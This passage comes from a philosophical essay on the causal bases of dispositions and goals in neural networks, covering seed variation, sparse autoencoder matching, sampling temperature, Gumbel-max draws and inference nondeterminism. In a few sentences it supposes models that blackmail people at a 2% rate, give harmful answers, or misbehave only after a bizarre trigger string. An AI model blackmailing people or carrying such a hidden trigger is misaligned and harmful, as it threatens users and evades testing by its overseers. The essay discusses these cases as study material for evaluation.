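Most of these differences are only in the labels, because the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary. Apart from the numbering, seeds 1 and 4 both have two previous-token heads and two induction heads, while seeds 2 and 3 have one of each. Removing one induction head might therefore do more damage in seeds 2 and 3, which have no second one.

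The evidence for convergence is therefore strongest for large-scale organization, and weaker for the number and position of particular components. However, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) report in *Position*, a paper on the science of training, that random variation across seeds has large effects near the point where a model first acquires an ability. Models near that point fall into clusters that generalize differently and have different internal mechanisms. Biderman and colleagues warn that researchers who average over seeds treat these differences as noise, often without deciding to.

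### Variation in the instrument

Some apparent differences between networks may come from the tools used to study them. A sparse autoencoder, for example, is a small network that learns a dictionary of features, each with its own direction, so that adding up a few of them approximately reproduces any activation of the network under study. Its training also depends on a random seed.

Peng and colleagues measured this effect by training pairs of dictionaries with different seeds on the same model, a Google system that turns text into vectors. They counted two features as a match if the cosine similarity of their directions was at least 0.7.

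| Features in each dictionary | Features with a match | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 470 | 91.8% |
| 4,096 | 3,564 | 87.0% |
| 32,768 | 17,856 | 54.5% |

The model's weights were the same throughout, so the causal bases of its dispositions cannot have varied. Peng and colleagues still argue that the model has stable underlying features, and that larger dictionaries recover more of them, starting with the most common. The number of matches did rise with dictionary size, though their share fell.

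The share of matches also depends on how long researchers train the dictionaries. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) used a stricter threshold of 0.9 and found that the overlap between seeds rose during training. It reached 19.8% after about 200 million activations for dictionaries of 16,384 features, and 30.7% after about half as many activations for dictionaries of 2,048 features. Dictionaries of both sizes trained repeatedly on only 12,288 activations had an overlap below 0.4%.

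Suppose researchers train one dictionary on each of two language models and find that only half of the features match. They should train two dictionaries on the same model with the same settings before concluding that the models work differently. If only half of those features match too, the first comparison gives no evidence of a difference between the models.

### Two agents that pass the same tests

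Most goal-dispositions are harder to compare across runs than the ability to do modular addition, because nobody can test them in every situation. Suppose two training runs produce agents that reach the coin in every test level. One agent's network responds to the coin's shape and the other's to its yellow color. All the coins in the tests are round and yellow, so the agents behave alike. In a level with a silver coin and a yellow gem, the first agent would go to the coin and the second to the gem.

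More tests of the same kind may not reveal the difference. If the agents behave differently in 1% of the levels that the game can generate, a test on 300 random levels has about a 5% chance of missing this. If the game never generates silver coins or yellow gems, no number of its levels will reveal a difference that depends on them. Langosco and colleagues found the same problem when the coin was always at the right-hand end, except that here the two possible dispositions belong to two different agents.

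Networks with different causal bases can still behave identically. Swapping neurons along with their connections never changes what a network does, and Clock and Pizza networks can agree on every possible sum. But if two agents respond to different features of a level, we have a specific reason to test them in levels where those features don't coincide.

The two agents shared the disposition to reach round, yellow coins, but not the disposition to reach coins of any color. A disposition depends on what an agent would do, including in levels that nobody has tried, so this difference existed before the test with the silver coin revealed it.

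If the agents would behave alike on every relevant level, a defender of the distinctness thesis can say that they share one disposition despite their different bases. Mumford can say that they have two instances of one type of disposition. Armstrong would more naturally say that the phrase "disposed to reach coins" refers to a different property in each agent.

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's view of belief supports counting one disposition. He thinks that believing your daughter is at school is just being disposed to act, think and feel in certain ways across a range of situations. For example, you would go to the school to meet her and be surprised to find her at home. On his view, it doesn't matter whether a neural network, a system of sentence-like symbols or an immaterial soul produces these dispositions. Schwitzgebel imagines aliens who behave and experience things almost exactly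 as we do but have a very different internal architecture. He thinks we should still say they have beliefs, because we want an account of belief to help us predict and explain such patterns.

If we extend this view to goals, two agents with the right dispositions both have the goal of reaching coins, whatever their weights. Schwitzgebel also allows for in-between cases, in which someone has some of the dispositions that go with a belief but not others. An agent that ignores silver coins might be an in-between case of having the goal of reaching coins.

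Even on this view, the weights matter as evidence. The agent's goal depends on what it would do in a wide range of levels, and tests cover only some of them. If researchers found that its network located coins by their color, they could predict that the agent would go to a yellow gem, even if they had never tested it on one.

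## Whether sampled outputs have a causal basis

If a user asks a language model the same question twice, it may answer "yes" the first time and "no" the second. Its weights are the same both times, so they cannot by themselves be sufficient for either answer. They might still be sufficient to determine the probability of each answer, which is all the 1982 definition requires of the basis of a probabilistic disposition.

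### From logits to a random draw

Once a language model has computed a logit for every token in its vocabulary, the system divides each logit by a number called the temperature. It then converts the results into probabilities with a formula called softmax:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*)

Here *z*ᵢ is the logit of token *i*, *T* is the temperature, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. If "yes" and "no" are the only tokens and the logit for "yes" is 2 higher, the probability of "yes" is 1/(1 + exp(−2/*T*)).

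| Temperature | Probability of "yes" | Probability of "no" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.27 |

A low temperature increases the differences between the logits, and a high one reduces them. At a temperature of 0 the formula would divide by zero, so systems pick the token with the highest logit instead.

At any other temperature, the system draws a token at random. One simple method is to generate a random number between 0 and 1. At a temperature of 1, the system outputs "yes" if the number is below 0.88 and "no" otherwise.

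### A basis for a chance

Prior and colleagues meant the causal thesis to cover irreducibly probabilistic dispositions, in which no further fact, even a hidden one, settles whether the response will occur. Radioactive decay is the usual example. An atom of radium-226 has about a 1-in-2,300 chance of decaying in any year. An atom that decays today may have been exactly like one that lasts another thousand years, so nothing about it guaranteed that it would decay today. But all atoms of radium-226 have the same kind of nucleus and the same chance of decay, while other isotopes differ in both. The structure of the nucleus is therefore a good candidate for the basis of the chance.

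The deterministic argument for the causal thesis has a counterpart for chances. Suppose a language model's draws were irreducibly random, and that the model would have a 0.88 chance of answering "yes" if given a certain prompt.

1. In the nearest world where someone gives the model the prompt, its chance of answering "yes" is 0.88.
2. That world has the same probabilistic laws as the actual one.
3. Those laws and the state of that world just before the answer settle the chance, although they leave the answer open.
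4. So something in that state is sufficient for the chance.
5. So the model has a property that, together with the prompt, is sufficient for the chance.

Step 3 is plausible for events that probabilistic laws cover, but some events might have no probability. Stamets (2020) describes "spontaneous powers", whose manifestations are possible in the circumstances but not necessitated by them. This definition does not require the manifestation to have any particular probability. If the manifestation were possible but had no probability, there would be no probability for a basis to be sufficient for. McKitrick's complaint that the 1982 paper ignores uncaused events applies here too.

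Step 5 has the same weakness as in the deterministic version, because part of the sufficient condition may lie outside the object. For example, an operator can lower the chance of "yes" to 0.73 by raising the temperature from 1 to 2, without changing the network.

It is also unclear whether a chance needs a cause. Causes produce events, and having a 0.88 chance is not an event. It seems more natural to say that a model has this chance in virtue of its weights, as a loaded die has a high chance of landing on six in virtue of where its mass lies. If so, the argument for chances doesn't require the doubtful inference from what the laws determine to what causes the response.

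But the argument establishes less for chances than for surefire dispositions. Taken literally, the 1982 definition requires a basis to be causally operative only if the disposition is surefire, so the basis of a chance could include a unit whose connection to the output has a weight of 0. It seems better to require that when the model does answer "yes", every part of the basis contributes to producing that answer.

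The weights can meet this requirement without guaranteeing the answer, because a cause need not make its effect inevitable. When the model gives the less likely answer, "no", the same weights help cause it. The 0.88 chance of "yes" and the 0.12 chance of "no" therefore have the same complete basis. Armstrong would have to count them as one disposition under two descriptions. This is reasonable when only two answers are possible, since neither chance could change without the other.

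### Chances that never show

Suppose one model has a 2% chance of giving a harmful answer to a prompt, and another has practically none. If we test each model once, both will probably give harmless answers. Even in 100 independent tests, the first model has a 13% chance of never giving a harmful answer. It takes 149 tests to bring that chance below 5%.

The two models still differ before anyone tests them, just as a fragile glass differs from a sturdy one before anyone strikes either. For a one-token answer, researchers can calculate the difference from the logits without sampling. For longer answers, they would have to add up the probabilities of every harmful text. There are far too many of these, so researchers usually estimate the chance of a harmful answer by sampling.

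However, a chance above zero can't be enough for a disposition in the ordinary sense. Softmax gives every token some probability at any temperature above 0, so unless a system excludes unlikely tokens before sampling, as many do, the model has some chance of producing any text its vocabulary allows. If any chance above zero were enough, the model would be disposed to write all of these texts, including every possible threat and sonnet.

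### Where the chance comes from

Most language models are less like radium than this suggests, because they usually sample using a pseudorandom generator, a program that computes a random-looking sequence of numbers from a starting number called the seed. The same seed always gives the same sequence, so anyone who knew the weights, the prompt, the temperature and the seed could usually work out the answer in advance.

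The main complication is that the logits can vary slightly from one request to the next. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains why users can get different answers even at a temperature of 0. Computers round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. For example, a computer evaluates (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0 but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1. When the lab added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders, it got 102 different totals.

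Contrary to a common explanation for varying outputs, Thinking Machines Lab argues that chips running a language model don't add up the results of parallel calculations in whatever order they arrive. Repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics chip gave exactly the same result each time.

The variation comes mainly from servers processing several users' requests together. The number of requests in a batch affects how the server groups its additions, and therefore how it rounds the results. The server would give the same results if it received exactly the same set of requests again, but no user controls what other users send.

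Engineers can remove this variation by making the order of addition independent of batch size. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar effort for SGLang, a program for running language models. With the deterministic version, two training runs of Qwen3-8B produced identical curves.

Rounding is unlikely to change the answer when one logit is 2 higher than the other. When two logits are almost tied, rounding can reverse their order, and a single different token can change everything that follows. In such cases the answer also depends on the other users' requests, which belong to the model's surroundings, so the weights and the prompt are not quite sufficient for the answer even at a temperature of 0.

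Philosophers disagree about whether the model can really have a 0.88 chance of answering "yes" if the whole process is deterministic. On a common view, chances other than 0 and 1 exist only if the fundamental laws are indeterministic. The 0.88 figure would then describe only how often "yes" comes up across different seeds, and the clause on probabilistic dispositions would not apply. Emery (2012) argues against this view in *Chance, Indeterminacy, and Explanation*. If Emery is right, determinism alone does not rule out a genuine chance of 0.88.

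The dispute makes little difference to the search for a basis in the network. An engineer could replace the pseudorandom generator with a radioactive decay detector. The draws would then be irreducibly random if anything is, but the weights, the logits and the figure of 0.88 would stay the same. Whatever in the network accounts for that figure therefore does so with either source of numbers.

### Separating the model from the noise

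The Gumbel-max construction is another way to draw a token. For each token, the system generates a separate random number *u*ᵢ between 0 and 1 and turns it into a noise term:

*g*ᵢ = −ln(−ln *u*ᵢ)

It then picks the token with the highest total of *z*ᵢ/*T* + *g*ᵢ.

This gives exactly the softmax probabilities. To see why, we can imagine that each token has an alarm that may go off at any moment, at an average rate of exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*), and that the first alarm to go off selects its token. A token's chance of being selected is its share of the total rate, which is the softmax formula. The negative logarithm of each alarm's time is *z*ᵢ/*T* + *g*ᵢ, so the token with the earliest alarm is the one with the highest total.

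The construction is useful because it separates the model's contribution from the noise's. Suppose the logits are 2 for "yes" and 0 for "no", the temperature is 1, and the noise terms are 0.1 and 1.5. The totals are 2.1 and 1.5, so the model answers "yes". If a researcher ablates a head that adds 1 to the logit for "yes" and keeps the noise the same, the totals become 1.1 and 1.5 and the model answers "no", so the head made the difference in this case.

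The ablation lowers the chance of "yes" from 0.88 to 0.73. With the same noise before and after, the answer changes in 15% of cases, always from "yes" to "no". With new noise, the two answers would differ in 32% of cases, including 9% in which the ablation would seem to have turned "no" into "yes". Also with new noise, an ablation that did nothing would seem to change the answer in 21% of cases.

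The answer a model would have given under the same noise depends on how the system samples tokens. Suppose tokens A, B and C have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the system uses a single random number between 0 and 1. It picks A if the number is below 0.5, B if it is between 0.5 and 0.8, and C if it is higher. If the number is 0.75, the system picks B. Now suppose an edit lowers only A's logit, which changes the probabilities to 0.2, 0.48 and 0.32. B's range is now 0.2 to 0.68, so the system picks C for the same number, although the logits of B and C have not changed.

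With Gumbel-max, lowering A's total could never make B lose to C. Both methods give the same probabilities before and after the edit, so what the model would have answered on a particular occasion depends on the program that makes the draw as well as on the weights.

### Weights, settings and seeds

The causal basis of a sampled answer could be the weights alone, the weights and decoding settings such as the temperature, or the weights, decoding settings and random seed together. In the two-token example, ignoring rounding, each candidate is sufficient for something different.

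| Candidate | What it suffices for, given the prompt |
|---|---|
| Weights | A logit for "yes" that is 2 higher than the logit for "no" |
| Weights and a temperature of 1 | A 0.88 chance of "yes" |
| Weights, temperature and seed | The answer itself |

The weights alone do not suffice for a 0.88 chance of "yes", but we can treat the sampling temperature as part of the stimulus. The network is then disposed to answer "yes" with a chance of 0.98 at a temperature of 0.5, 0.88 at a temperature of 1, and so on. The weights, as the architecture connects them, can be the basis of this family of dispositions.

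A company that offers a model to customers may fix the temperature itself. The complete system then has a 0.88 chance of answering "yes" in response to the prompt alone, and the temperature setting is part of that disposition's basis. Lewis's requirement that a basis be complete gives different results for the network and the system because they are different objects.

Including the seed makes the disposition surefire. But a system usually generates new pseudorandom numbers for each request, so the numbers that led to one answer, like the exact angle at which a stone hits a window, are not a lasting state that could explain a tendency. They also have no special connection to the answer, since the numbers that produce "yes" here might produce "no" after a slightly different prompt.

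The case is different if an operator fixes the seed permanently. Suppose the system uses a single number to draw each token, and the fixed seed always gives 0.93 for the first token. The system then answers "no" every time it receives this prompt, although its network gives "yes" a probability of 0.88 and "no" a probability of 0.12. The system has a surefire disposition to answer "no" to the prompt, and the seed is part of the basis of that disposition. The network still has its own disposition to favor "yes", which anyone could reveal by changing the seed.

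People who ask whether a model has a goal usually mean a tendency that would persist across random seeds and ordinary sampling temperatures. The weights are the natural candidate for the causal basis of such a tendency, with sampling counted as part of the stimulus.

### Fifty steps towards a goal

Small chances of error matter more in long tasks. If an agent has a 0.98 chance of staying on course at each step, and the steps are independent, its chance of staying on course for 50 steps is

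0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36

To have a 0.9 chance of completing the whole task without a mistake, an agent would need about a 0.998 chance of taking the right step each time. An agent could therefore have a strong disposition to take the right step and still make a mistake in most long tasks.

However, an agent that pursues a goal may correct its mistakes. Suppose that an agent has a 0.02 chance of going off course at each step and, whenever it is off course, a 0.5 chance of returning at the next step. Its chance of being on course after 50 steps is about 0.5/(0.5 + 0.02), or 0.96, even though its chance of never having left the course is only 0.36. Two agents with the same chance of error per step could therefore differ greatly in how often they reach the goal.

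The weights that produce these corrections are part of the basis of the agent's goal-disposition. Researchers who tested only single steps from a correct course might never observe their effect, because the agent would have nothing to correct.

Mistakes can also make further mistakes more likely. A language model's earlier output becomes part of its prompt, so one bad token changes the stimulus for every later step. An agent that writes down a false conclusion may then rely on it, and its chance of recovering may be much lower than 0.5.

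### When a frequent behavior is a disposition

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Manley and Ryan Wasserman hold that an object is disposed to give a response in certain conditions if and only if it would do so in a suitable proportion of the cases that meet those conditions. A case is a scenario that specifies everything causally relevant to the response. This includes the force and angle of the blow for a glass, and the exact prompt, temperature, seed and batch size for a language model.

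Manley and Wasserman wanted to explain comparisons, such as the claim that one glass is more disposed to break than another. The statement that a glass would break if struck doesn't come in degrees, but the proportion of cases in which it would break does. Similarly, a model that would answer "yes" with 88% of seeds is more disposed to do so than one that would with 73%.

The account also applies to the system with a permanently fixed seed. The network counts as disposed to answer "yes" because it would do so in most cases, even though its actual seed always leads to "no". Conversely, a model that misbehaves only after one bizarre string of characters is disposed to misbehave in response to that string but not in general, just as a sturdy block with one weak spot is not fragile.

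Irreducibly random responses fit the account less well. If nothing determines whether a radium atom will decay, then even a fully specified case leaves open whether it will. One could amend the account by averaging the chance of the response over the cases instead of counting the cases in which it would occur.

The suitable proportion depends partly on context. We might reasonably call a model disposed to blackmail people if it did so at 2% of opportunities, but we would not call it disposed to tell jokes if it told one in 2% of conversations. Barbara Vetter's alternative account, which defines a disposition by its manifestation alone, depends on context in the same way. She compares "is disposed to" with "can", and holds that an object has a disposition if it would give the response in a sufficiently large proportion of the relevant cases. Since a sampled model can produce almost any text,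 which dispositions it counts as having must depend mostly on the required proportion.

The encyclopedia raises two difficulties for Manley and Wasserman. It is unclear how much weight each case should have, and it is hard to compare the sizes of infinite sets of cases. Language models largely avoid the second difficulty, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows only a finite number of prompts of a given length, about 10⁴⁷ for ten tokens.

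The problem of weighting remains, because almost all of those prompts are gibberish. Researchers would learn little about how the model treats people from a proportion that counted them all equally. They have to choose which cases matter, such as prompts that users actually send, and whether a model counts as disposed to do something may depend on that choice.

Agents with different dispositions can also produce the same overall proportion. Suppose one agent has a 0.9 chance of going for a coin on open ground and a 0.1 chance on ledges, while another has a 0.5 chance in both places. If the two placements are equally common, each agent goes for the coin half the time. But the first has a strong disposition mostly limited to open ground, while the second has a weaker one that covers both places.

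Even a high proportion of successes can be accidental, as in the earlier experiments with coins, so researchers have to move the target and observe where the agent goes. If the agent's moves are sampled, they also have to run it with many seeds for each target position. If moving the coin from the right of the starting point to the left raises the agent's probability of going left from 0.1 to 0.9, the agent is responding to the coin's location, even though it will sometimes go the wrong way. The basis of its disposition has to account for that change in probability, but not for each wrong turn.
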